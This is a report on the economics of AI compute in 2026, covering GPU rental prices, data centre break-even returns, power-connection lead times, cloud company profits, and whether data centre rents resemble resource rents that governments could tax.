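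The price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose much further. Tunguz (2026) gives the spring prices from Ornn, a company that publishes a GPU price index, and InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) gives the later prices.

| B200, dollars per hour | Ornn | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | 2.31 | – |
| April 2026 | 4.95 | 3.68 |
| Early September 2026 | 6.38 | 5.52 |
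| Early December 2026 | 8.92 | 6.62 |

Part of this increase seems to correct an unusually low starting price. Temple 8, in *The Architecture of the Future*, puts the B200's output at about 12,300 tokens (units of text) a second, four times the H100's. Yet in March the B200 cost about the same to rent as an H100 on a one-year contract. By 28 November it cost 3.2 times as much, at $9.52 against $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). On Temple 8's figures, the B200 was still slightly cheaper per token.

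### Why published prices disagree

Cloud companies post an on-demand price and seldom change it. When they run out of GPUs, the posted price can stay the same even though nobody can rent one at that price. This helps explain why the composite H100 index hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38%. SemiAnalysis considers the share of GPUs in use a better sign of demand for on-demand rentals than the price.

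Spot prices can move much faster. In spring, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, when Ornn's index was below $5. But little of the market trades this way. Most rentals, by value, are on contracts of at least several months, at privately negotiated prices. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts. They pay less per hour because the owner doesn't have to find other customers and can borrow against the contract.

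EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of the H100's hourly price in October 2026. An index of completed neocloud rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, whose customers can usually bargain for a discount. The median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers, and each listing counts equally whether or not anyone rents at that price. The index is also a reading at one moment, while the listings cover most of a week. An owner who forecast revenue from the advertised price could therefore expect 29% more than large customers pay.

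The B200 price measures also differ. In December, Ornn's was 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's, which gives extra weight to hyperscalers and excludes implausibly large jumps. Both rose over the autumn, so the direction is much clearer than the size of the increase.

### Who gains from higher prices?

The B200 has the same type of processor as the GB200 in the earlier break-even calculation. If it also costs as much to own, an owner who bought B200s in late 2025 has invested $76,000 per GPU, including the building, and needs $3.67 for each of 6,132 paid hours in the first year to earn an ordinary return. An owner who rents them out at the current market price would have fallen about $8,300 per GPU a year short of that return at Ornn's March price. At December prices, the owner would earn a surplus of about $18,000 per GPU a year by SemiAnalysis' measure or $32,000 by Ornn's.

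CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that a cloud company can recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. At $8.92 an hour, nine months of rent minus running costs comes to about $40,000, the price of a B200 in late 2025 according to Temple 8. Recovering the full $76,000 would take about 17 months, which is still very fast for equipment that should last five years.

This surplus is a quasi-rent because the owner had already bought the chips. It bought them when rental prices were falling, so it did not need $8.92 an hour to justify the investment. The higher price cannot bring more GPUs into service immediately, but it gives other companies a reason to order them. Some of the surplus also compensates the owner for the risk that prices would stay near their March level.

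Temple 8 argues that a B200 is not a depreciating asset in the traditional sense, because expensive memory has raised the cost of replacing it. An owner could sell the chip at a profit. But buyers would pay more mainly because they expected high rental income, so adding the resale gain to that future income would count the same money twice. Both would shrink when new supply arrived.

Owners with long contracts do not get this windfall. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for a year's use of a megawatt. The last column converts those figures into hourly prices, assuming each GPU needs 2 kilowatts and the customer pays for every hour.

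| Contract | $ million per megawatt per year | $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about 40 | 9.13 |
| IREN, recent three-year contracts | over 20 | over 4.57 |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | 18.2–18.7 | 4.16–4.27 |
| Nscale, average of long contracts | 13.45 | 3.07 |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | 9.7 | 2.21 |

IREN's contract with Microsoft brings in about $19,400 a year per GPU. In the earlier calculation, an owner needed almost exactly that much for a 12% return, renting out each GPU for 6,132 hours a year at a constant price of $3.16 an hour. IREN therefore seems to earn roughly an ordinary return, while Microsoft pays $2.21 an hour for GPU time that rented for three or four times as much on short-term contracts in December. The customer gets the windfall, as Chinese steel mills did under annual ore contracts. SemiAnalysis has heard that some customers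 are subdividing their clusters and subletting them.

A company that buys chips now has higher costs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build, or $50 million per megawatt, and used a revenue figure of $40 billion a year. That figure matches CoreWeave's price for contracts of three to six months, but nobody has promised to pay that much for five years. At Huang's building cost, and with the same asset lives as before, an owner needs about $12.5 million per megawatt a year for five years to earn 12%.

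Some new owners need more than that. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt because its customers have good credit ratings. But investors now want 15–16% on its ordinary bonds, which finance its next data centres. At a required return of 16%, a data centre would need yearly revenue of $13.9 million per megawatt, slightly more than Nscale's average.

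IREN's contract with Nvidia pays well above that, but it may be unusual because Nvidia has a reason to support companies that buy its chips. CFi.CN reports that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for cloud customers. IREN's recent three-year contracts look even better. At $20 million a year, they would repay nearly all of a $50 million investment with a 12% return, and IREN would still own the building and the three-year-old chips.

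IREN could offer this capacity because it already had sites with electricity. A company that starts with bare land typically takes about two years to open a data centre, and the price may be very different by then. Of the three kinds of owner, only those who bought early and kept their prices flexible have clearly gained. A new buyer may also do well, but its profit depends on already having a site or on the shortage lasting.

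### How long can the surplus last?

Servers take months to arrive, but getting the electricity to run them can take years. Most of the lead times below come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study of American sites. The server time comes from SemiAnalysis, and the foundry time from TSMC's chief executive.

| New supply | Approximate wait |
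|---|---|
| Blackwell servers, spring 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Solar panels and batteries at the site | 2 years |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years, sometimes longer |
| Transformers and other grid equipment | Often several years |
| Gas power plant at the site | 3–4 years |
| New gas turbine, by quoted waiting lists | 4–7 years |
| New chipmaking process and its capacity | 5–7 years |

Most companies can work on several of these steps at once, and many ordered equipment or joined a grid queue before prices rose. The shortage could therefore ease well before a company starting today could finish them all. But memory makers and TSMC also have to expand, and a delay in any one input can keep a data centre from opening.

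Local opposition may add to the wait. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects AI to become more expensive to provide, partly because of resistance to data centre construction, which was an issue in the November elections. People object partly because of household bills. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report by Virginia's legislature which found that data centre growth could add $37 a month to a typical home's costs. If councils and states approve fewer sites, companies will build less new capacity in response to high prices.

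Demand is the other uncertainty. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) found that average model prices fell 39% from the previous month, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October. Phillips reports that the heaviest business users are slowing their spending the most, and concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge.

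Falling token prices alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. If better software doubles the text a GPU produces, an AI developer can halve its token price and still earn the same revenue per GPU-hour. Spending that grows 8% a month would be 2.5 times as high after a year. But if GPU rental prices keep rising faster than revenue per GPU, developers will eventually have to rent less or raise more money from investors. SemiAnalysis thinks prices could go much higher before customers cut back, because it estimates that AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost. SemiAnalysis helps arrange GPU rentals, so it has an interest in an active market.

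By late November, the evidence was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic had returned some chips. New American restrictions on remote use by Chinese companies had also freed capacity. InternetUA quoted the head of one neocloud, who estimated that about one gigawatt might return to the market, too little in his view to cause an extraordinary glut. Ornn found only a small, one-time fall in on-demand prices.

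Servers can go unsold even when customers want more compute. CFi.CN reports concern that chips may arrive faster than data centres can house them. In that case, servers would pile up while GPUs already running stayed expensive, and the rent would move from chip sellers to owners of powered sites. This explanation fits SpaceX's price cut less well, because its chips already had power. But even $11 is three times the break-even price of $3.67.

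### The case for a lasting rent on powered sites

A site with electricity is harder to copy than a chip, and its owner can replace the chips and keep the connection. Newkirk and colleagues tried to measure how much an earlier connection is worth. They compared the grid with three off-grid designs for powering a data centre, one using natural gas and two combining solar panels with batteries. Each had to supply 100,000 H100s, a load of about 131 megawatts, in at least 99% of hours.

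They then added the value of the computing lost before each system was ready, at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Leaving the GPUs idle for a year costs $2.1 billion. Solar takes two years, so waiting five years for a grid connection would cost $6.3 billion more in lost computing, before discounting.

Differences in the cost of electricity are small by comparison. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, the cheaper solar design supplies electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. Grid electricity costs less than 6 cents in parts of Texas, so solar would add roughly $185 million a year. The gain from opening one year earlier would cover about 11 years of that extra cost. Solar was the cheapest option in 85% of American locations once the study included the cost of delay, although the grid was usually cheaper when that cost was left out. If a gas plant could open in three years instead of four, solar would still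 be cheapest in about 55% of locations.

These estimates overstate the cost of waiting, because a company that knows its grid connection is five years away would not buy the chips today, or could use them elsewhere. It would lose only the surplus left after paying for the chips, not all of the revenue. The grid times are also uncertain, because they measure how long new power plants, rather than data centres, wait for a connection. Carnegie estimated a much lower cost for a year's delay because it treated the rents as postponed, not lost.

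At December's prices, however, even the surplus is large. A megawatt powers about 500 B200s, so the earlier estimates of $18,000 and $32,000 per GPU imply a rent of $9–16 million per megawatt for each year sooner that a data centre opens. Opening a year sooner could therefore be worth as much as the building and power equipment, which cost about $12 million per megawatt.

Better chips may make a connection more valuable. At the prices of 28 November, if customers paid for every hour, a megawatt of H100s could earn about $20 million a year and a megawatt of B200s about $42 million. If demand keeps growing and local politics strictly limit new sites, owners of existing connections would be much like Ricardo's landlords. They could earn a rent through several generations of chips, even if competition left only an ordinary return on the chips.

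### What could limit that rent?

On-site generation is the most important limit on these rents. If enough companies can build their own solar power in two years, the price of compute only has to cover the cost of those sites. A site with cheap grid electricity would then earn a differential rent equal to its savings on power. If grid power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and on-site solar costs 27, the saving is about 48 cents per paid GPU-hour, or $1.5 million a year per megawatt. That is far below the $9–16 million implied by current prices, though it would still be worth about $12 million per megawatt if it lasted indefinitely and investors required a 12% return.

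The limit depends on solar being as quick to build as the study assumes. A site of this size needs hundreds to thousands of acres, and Newkirk and colleagues did not model trouble acquiring the land. Some safety equipment for the cheaper design is not yet on sale, and a conventional design costs 33 cents per kilowatt-hour in the same place. In foggy northern California, solar power could cost 61 cents even with the cheaper design. Developers can avoid the cloudiest places when they train models, but they have less choice when a data centre must be near its users to answer them quickly.

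Data centres can also make better use of the existing grid. Utilities build for the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity at other times. A data centre that agreed to stop drawing grid power for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, would lose at most about 1% of its revenue. If that got it connected a year earlier, it would gain a year's revenue. Operators could reduce the loss further by using batteries to keep urgent work running and postponing the rest. Newkirk and colleagues found that raising a solar site's availability from 99% to 99.9% was not worth the cost at any location.

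Developers can also build data centres in other countries, especially for training. The ten countries in Carnegie's model had average times to power of 22 to 42 months, so a severe shortage in the United States should lead developers to build some projects abroad. American export controls make this harder. By late November Nvidia had told manufacturers to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to EconoTimes. If chips can go to fewer places, the remaining sites become more valuable.

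Even if the rent lasts, the data centre's owner may not receive it. A landowner with a grid connection can charge for the expected surplus in advance, as owners of the best shale land did. A utility could charge more for connections, and governments could tax the gain. Utilities now often spread the cost of new grid equipment over all their customers, which leaves more of the surplus with the site's owner. Companies that obtained land and power before others wanted them are the most likely to keep the rent.

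### How to tell a lasting rent from a temporary one

The price of powered land can help show how long investors expect the shortage to last, if buyers compare sites by when their electricity arrives. A site with power today would be valuable however long the shortage lasts, but a site that will not have power until 2031 should be valuable only if investors expect the shortage to continue. If the later site's price stayed far above the cost of its land and equipment, that would be good evidence that investors expect a lasting rent.

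The prices tenants get when they resell their contracts give quicker information. In spring, tenants could profit by subletting their GPUs as the market rose. By December, some AI developers were trying to rent out capacity they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. If tenants can still charge more than they pay, compute remains scarce. If they have to accept less, the original owners will probably face lower prices when the contracts end.

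Prices on long contracts show how long customers expect the shortage to last. In April SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some buyers would pay extra to secure future capacity. By October long contracts were clearly cheaper per year. When a megawatt costs $40 million for the first year of the shortage but $60 million for three years, a customer who takes the longer contract is in effect paying $10 million a year for the last two years, which is less than the $12.5 million a year a new owner needs.

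This comparison is rough, because the contracts cover different chips and owners accept lower prices in return for a secure income. But it suggests that customers expect most of the shortage to pass within a year or so. Futures would give a cleaner measure. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that CME had planned to list them for the H100 and B200 on that date. But a low price for a B200 in 2029 could mean only that newer chips had made it less useful. To find a lasting rent, an analyst would have to compare the price with the cost of doing the same work on a new chip at a new site.

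The most direct test is the return on projects that companies started after prices rose. Their owners paid 2026 prices for chips, memory and land, so their accounts will not include the windfall on equipment bought earlier for less. The test should cover all these projects, including those that fail. American data centres usually open about two years after approval, so one approved in late 2026 would open in late 2028, and its first full year of results would come about a year later.

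## What have data centre owners earned so far, and what are they betting on?

Amazon and Google have reported strong profits from their cloud businesses during the AI boom, probably more than investors required. CoreWeave's operating profit in late 2025 covered only a fraction of its interest bill. Landlords, who own data centre buildings but not the chips inside, expect roughly ordinary returns on new projects. All of them are betting that demand for AI will keep growing very fast. Even if it does, competition could leave the last dollar they invest earning only an ordinary return.

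### Profits at the large cloud companies

The table covers the quarter to September 2026. The figures for AWS come from Amazon (2026), those for Google Cloud from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and those for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, from 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

| | Revenue, $ billion | Growth in a year | Operating profit, $ billion | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
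|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 36% | 24% |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | – | – | – |

Microsoft reports profit only for broader divisions, so Azure's margin is unknown.

The CMA estimates that AWS earned 23–37% a year on its capital from 2020 to 2024, before most of the AI spending. A rough way to judge the newer investment is to compare the rise in yearly cloud profit with what the parent company spent on property and equipment. Equipment takes time to start earning, so the next table compares the rise with two different years of spending. Yearly profit is calculated as one quarter's profit multiplied by four.

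| | Rise in yearly operating profit, $ billion | As a share of spending in the year to September 2026 | As a share of spending in the year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 25.6 | 12% | 22% |
| Google Cloud | 30.1 | 19% | 39% |

The required return was 10–14% before tax, so on these figures Google Cloud easily exceeded it and AWS probably did too. The calculation understates returns in one way, because it counts everything the parent company bought as cloud investment, including Amazon's warehouses, robots and satellites. But it also attributes all the growth in profit to AI investment. If AWS's older services would have increased its profit by 15% anyway, its estimated return falls to 9–16%, which no longer clearly exceeds the required return.

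Some of the extra profit also has little to do with owning data centres. Google Cloud now sells complete systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and earns a chip designer's profit on them. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these sales contributed meaningfully to its growth. AWS earns part of its margin by reselling access to Claude and other models. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed part of Azure's growth to engineers who got more work out of existing chips and to better prices for the output of advanced models.

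Much of the companies' computing has no market price. Google uses its chips to run search and train Gemini, and Meta, which spent $72 billion in 2025, uses most of its capacity for its own products. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of any rise in its advertising income comes from AI, or how much it would have paid another company for the same computing.

Net profit is an even worse guide, because it includes gains and losses on investments in other companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's net profit was $62.6 billion, but Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $8.7 billion on shares it owned, which helped to cut its net profit by 24%.

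### Why profitable companies are running out of cash

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's was −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, and the company raised $28.7 billion from new bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares.

A company can spend more cash than it takes in even when its investments earn a normal return. Suppose it buys the four-year machines described earlier, which bring in $31.55 a year for each $100 spent, and doubles its spending every year. If it spends $100 this year, it spent $50, $25, $12.50 and $6.25 in the previous four. Those older machines bring in about $30 this year, so the company is $70 short of cash even though every machine earns an ordinary 10%. Part of Alphabet's outflow also came from items such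 as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and growing stocks of goods. These absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, and without them free cash flow would have been positive.

Profit looks healthier than cash flow partly because most of the spending has not yet been deducted from profit. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. Companies do not depreciate a data centre while they are building it. This keeps profit higher for a while, but the unfinished data centre counts as capital and earns nothing yet, which lowers the reported return. Over the last four quarters Alphabet spent about $160 billion. If those assets last eight years on average, they will add $20 billion a year to depreciation, some of which is already being recorded. By comparison, Google Cloud's operating profit is currently about $44 billion a year.

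Microsoft has been in a stronger position. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders. But part of Microsoft's advantage that quarter was only a matter of timing. Its cash spending of $39.4 billion was 14% below analysts' forecasts, and Hood said some compute from outside suppliers would arrive later than planned.

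These companies cannot easily stop. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run beyond 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Their customers have also made large commitments. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%*), and AWS had $578 billion, according to reports of Amazon's October earnings call. The value of those contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. OpenAI, which still relies on investors for much of its cash, accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's total at the end of 2025.

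### CoreWeave and Nebius before and after depreciation

The economics of renting out GPUs are easier to see at neoclouds, because they have no search engine or office software business. CoreWeave's results for 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 depend heavily on which costs are included.

| CoreWeave, $ million | 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,915 | 1,365 |
| Adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation | 1,219 | 838 |
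| Operating profit, after depreciation | 324 | 52 |
| Interest | 361 | 311 |

Before depreciation, CoreWeave kept 61 cents of each dollar of revenue in the 2025 quarter. After depreciation and some other costs, such as pay in shares, it kept 4 cents. Depreciation is the cost of chips that will have to be replaced, so the first measure is a very poor guide to whether the business is profitable.

CoreWeave earned a very low return on its capital. Its operating profit was a sixth of its interest bill, so its return would have been only a sixth of the interest rate it paid even if all its capital had been borrowed. Tax benefits and other income reduced its net loss to $110 million.

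CoreWeave's quarterly revenue more than doubled while its operating margin fell from 17% in 2024 to 4% in the 2025 quarter. Fast growth explains part of the fall, because a neocloud starts paying for buildings, power and staff before all of its customers' GPUs are running. CoreWeave's results should improve as its new sites fill up, but the 2026 price rise should help less because the company had already signed many long contracts.

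Nebius was at an earlier stage. In the third quarter of 2025 it had revenue of $146 million, lost about $5 million before interest, tax and depreciation, and made a net loss of about $120 million. It spent $956 million on equipment and buildings, more than six times its revenue. Because it was expanding so quickly, one quarter's loss is almost no help in predicting what the new equipment will earn. Nebius depreciated its servers over four years and CoreWeave over six, so their profits after depreciation are hard to compare.

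Neoclouds have to earn more than the interest rate on their safest debt, which is about 7% at CoreWeave, because their other lenders and their shareholders take more risk. If a contract does little more than repay the loans, the shareholders' profit depends on what the chips earn after it ends.

That later income may be worth little. In the break-even example, a GPU and its share of the building cost $76,000. If the GPU still rents for $1 an hour in a sixth year, it would bring in about $4,700 after running costs. Discounted at 12%, that is worth about $2,400 when the owner buys the GPU, or 3% of the investment. Shareholders need either a good price in the first contract or a second one well above $1 an hour.

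### Landlords: Equinix and Digital Realty

Equinix and Digital Realty mostly provide space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. This spares them the risk of owning servers that new chips make obsolete, though their buildings can also become outdated.

Digital Realty told investors in 2025 that it expected a yield of about 12% on the data centres it was developing. That yield is the yearly rent after operating costs, divided by the cost of the project, once tenants have moved in, and it leaves out depreciation. If a $100 building brings in $12 a year for 25 years and is then worthless, the investor earns about 11% a year. If it lasts only 15 years, the return drops to about 8.4%. Rising rents would raise both returns, and head office costs would lower them. If investors require 8% from a building with long leases, new projects offer an ordinary return or a little more.

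Equinix reported a much higher return on its established data centres, about 26% of their original cost in cash each year. Many of these buildings house hundreds of directly connected networks. A newcomer can build an identical hall next door but cannot easily persuade all those networks to move, so Equinix may be earning an economic rent there. Some of the 26% also comes from comparing today's income with old construction costs.

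Equinix as a whole looks far less profitable. In 2024 it had an operating profit of $1.3 billion on about $35 billion of assets, or roughly 4%. The profit is after depreciation, head office costs and write-downs, and the assets include unfinished buildings and the premiums Equinix paid for other companies. Neither 26% nor 4% is a good forecast for a new AI data centre, which usually serves one or two very large tenants who have little need to share a building with many other networks.

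### How well did the sceptics' calculations hold up?

Kupperman's 2025 estimate, that new data centres would lose $40 billion of value a year while earning $15–20 billion of revenue, is a useful test because he published his working. Firstlinks' *Simple maths says the AI investment boom ends badly* reprints the post. He began with $400 billion of data centre spending in 2025 and assumed that the assets last ten years on average. He guessed that an AI business would eventually keep 25% of its revenue after costs other than depreciation. Covering the depreciation would then take $160 billion of revenue a year, and a 20% return on the investment would take $480 billion:

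($40 billion + 20% × $400 billion) ÷ 25% = $480 billion

A follow-up on Kuppy's Korner, *An AI Addendum*, cut the assumed asset life from ten years to between three and five, which raised the revenue needed to break even to $320–480 billion.

His spending figure was close to the roughly $420 billion that Wachter and Wachter count for 2025. His first depreciation estimate was too low, and his second was probably too high. With the asset lives used earlier, five years for servers and fifteen for buildings, $400 billion of data centres would lose about $63 billion of value a year.

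Kupperman's estimate of the revenue needed was too high mainly because he assumed a 25% margin. He justified the margin by the cost of electricity and technical staff, and admitted that it was a guess. But running a GPU costs about $1,400 a year, while an owner who charges the constant break-even price takes in about $19,400. On that basis, $400 billion of data centres needs roughly $100 billion of revenue a year for five years to earn a 12% return. A much larger figure is reasonable only if it covers the whole AI industry, including the model developers' research, wages and marketing.

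Revenue has also grown much faster than he expected. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, yearly revenue at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure rose by a combined $157 billion. If their older services would have grown by 15% without AI, about $115 billion of that increase came from AI. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together invested $288 billion in 2025, which by the same calculation needs about $73 billion of revenue a year. The new AI revenue seems to exceed that, although some of it came from equipment they bought in 2026 and some pays for models and software instead of compute.

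Kupperman asked what would happen if companies doubled their spending in 2026, and they are doing so. Another $755 billion of data centres would need about $190 billion of yearly revenue on top of what the earlier ones require. He was also right to warn about suppliers who finance their own customers, as the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel did during the fibre boom. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, a major customer of both. Part of their cloud revenue could therefore disappear if investors stopped funding AI developers, even if the public kept using AI.

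Wang and Chen's view in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) is between Kupperman's and the optimists'. They see real revenue and high margins at the largest infrastructure companies, but signs of a bubble in speculative data centre projects and some privately owned AI developers. The accounts of Amazon, Google and CoreWeave fit this view fairly well.

### What Amazon needs to happen

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to invest $220 billion in 2026 and says AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also expects AWS to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). From today's $184 billion, that requires growth of about 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

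At the cost and asset lives used earlier, $220 billion of data centres needs about $56 billion of new revenue a year to earn a 12% return. AWS would add about $74 billion if it grew by 40%, and 30% growth would be enough. But AWS also has to pay for software engineers, sales staff and other companies' models. If only three-quarters of the new revenue were payment for compute, even 40% growth would give Amazon little more than an ordinary return.

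The calculation makes the target too high by counting all of Amazon's investment as new data centres, but too low by ignoring the need to replace old equipment. Amazon also expects to spend considerably more in 2027, so the revenue it needs will keep rising. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day of the results, when the company also gave a cautious sales forecast for the holiday season.

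### How much more productive would AI have to become?

Wachter and Wachter use data on Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They assume that these companies are investing sensibly and calculate how productive AI must be for that to be true.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

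They treat 2022 as a normal year in which companies only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the $155 billion spent on replacements that year implies an initial stock of $620 billion. They also assume that the last dollar invested has zero net present value, so the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity.

Between 2024 and 2027 the companies are due to invest $2,452 billion. That has to cover the increase in their capital and the wear on the larger stock, which gives:

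rise in productivity = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The result depends on the figure for investment in 2027, which is an estimate from contracts and company statements. If investment in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast of $755 billion, the result would be about 2.4. Amazon and Alphabet have each raised their 2026 plans by roughly $20 billion since the paper's forecasts, but this hardly changes the result. The required return, which Wachter and Wachter set at 15% a year after inflation, makes no difference because it affects the old and new capital stocks equally.

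The 2.7 figure measures what managers must believe, and Wachter and Wachter say clearly that managers could be wrong. They also discuss a race in which each company builds as though it will win most of the market. Total investment would then be too high even if each company's plan were sensible on its own. The same calculation for individual companies gives a rise of 2.0 times at Amazon and 6.1 times at Oracle. Oracle started with very little capital, so its figure mostly reflects how aggressively it is expanding.

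Wachter and Wachter consider two more productivity jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance of happening. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are assumptions.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP | AI capital, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 1.8 |
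| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 4.7 |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 12.8 |

AI's share of output starts at about 3%. The addition to GDP is the cumulative gain by about 2030, on top of ordinary growth elsewhere in the economy. Wachter and Wachter cite a far less optimistic estimate than even the moderate scenario: in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

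All of this growth could happen without the last dollar invested earning a rent. In the most extreme scenario, AI capital grows to about twenty times its original level and AI produces more than a third of the economy's output, but a company that adds one more data centre still expects only the required 15% return. Customers, workers and owners of scarce inputs could gain enormously while that return stays the same.

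### Could AI raise the return on all capital?

Transformative AI might, however, raise the ordinary return on capital. In most models of the economy, adding more machines without more workers makes each extra machine less useful. If AI could do nearly all human work, including designing and building more machines, companies could keep adding capital without pushing its return down so quickly. Anyone with savings might then earn far more than today.

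Wachter and Wachter estimate how rapid growth could affect the returns investors require. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. Shares also become riskier, because they do best when AI succeeds and everyone is already rich, which is when extra money is worth least. Investors therefore want a higher average return to hold them.

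In the model with moderately cautious investors, if AI eventually accounts for the whole economy, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2% and the extra return on shares rises from 0.4% to 3.5%. In the moderate scenario, where AI's share of the economy stays fixed, the sum of the two rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. The direction of these changes is more believable than their sizes, which are doubtful because the model's starting extra return of 0.4% is far below the several percentage points by which shares have historically beaten safe investments.

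A higher return on all capital would not be a rent for data centre owners, because they would have to offer investors more to raise money. It could also hurt owners that have already built. If the required return rose from 12% to 16%, an owner would need about 50 cents more per GPU-hour in the first year to break even. An owner that had already signed a five-year contract yielding 12% would earn less than its investors could get elsewhere.

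The distinction matters when someone reports a very high return. Suppose a data centre earns 28% in a year. Investors required 10% from an average business before AI, and they now require 12% because returns have risen everywhere. They require another 3 percentage points from data centres because demand is so uncertain. When the owner built this one, it thought strong and weak demand were equally likely. It expected to earn 28% if demand was strong and 8% if it was weak, so its expected return was 18%.

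| Part of the 28% return | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary return before AI | 10 |
| Increase in the return on all capital | 2 |
| Reward for the extra risk | 3 |
| Rent the owner expected when it built | 3 |
| Luck | 10 |

Only 3 of the 28 points are a rent that the owner could have counted on. The 10 points that came from luck are a quasi-rent while they last, but they don't suggest that the next project will earn the same. Averaging returns across many projects, good and bad, would remove the effect of luck. To separate rent from a higher ordinary return, an analyst would also need to check what investors were earning on other assets of similar risk.

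Wachter and Wachter's assumptions produce a similar spread of returns without any rent. A company that invests in 2028, when there is an even chance of another jump in AI productivity, would earn about 28% the next year on the last dollar it invested if the jump came and about 2% if it did not. The average of the two is 15%, the return investors required.

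## Should a country treat data centres like a resource boom?

A government can tax much of the rent from iron ore or oil and still keep the industry, because the deposit cannot move. A company planning a data centre can often build it in another country, and if competition leaves it only an ordinary return, there is little rent to tax. Norway has collected a large share of its oil rent, while Australia has collected much less from its gas. Some Australian politicians now fear that their country will also collect too little from data centres. They have good reason to protect households from higher power bills, but the gas boom is a poor guide to how much tax data centres could pay. A country may still want to host them for reasons other than tax revenue.

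### Why it matters that ore cannot move

The owner of a Pilbara mine cannot move the ore deposit to another country. If the mine earns a rent of $60 on each $100 of sales and the state takes half the rent, the owner still earns $30 more than an ordinary return, so it keeps mining.

A data centre company compares countries before it builds. Suppose an Australian site would earn it $5 of rent on each $100 of sales and a Canadian site $4. Australia can tax up to $1 of that rent before the company prefers Canada. If a shortage of compute raised the rents to $35 and $34, the limit would still be $1, because a country can tax only the advantage of its location. In Carnegie's model, a data centre in the best country was worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, so that advantage is usually small.

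Australia may have more to offer investors than most countries. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney wrote in The Conversation that companies will pay a premium for places with plentiful land and renewable energy. In *Speech to Sydney Institute*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, emphasised political stability and Australia's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He said investors' main fear is that a project will become stranded during its 30-year life. If they are willing to pay to reduce that risk, Australia could charge a modest tax without losing them.

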